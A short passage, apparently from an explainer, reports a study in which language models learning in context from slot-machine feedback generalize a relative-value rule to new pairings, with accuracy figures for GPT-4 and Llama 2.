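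This is misgeneralization. In most of the original pairs, "pick the machine that wins here" and "pick the machine that pays more" lead to the same choice, and the feedback there is accurate. The two rules diverge only in the new pairings. The models learned only from the record in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Hayes and colleagues also found preliminary signs of relative values inside a model trained only to predict text, so training on human preferences is probably not the only cause. All four models in the main experiments date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, chose correctly in 84.7% of the new pairings, compared with 64.1% for Llama 2.
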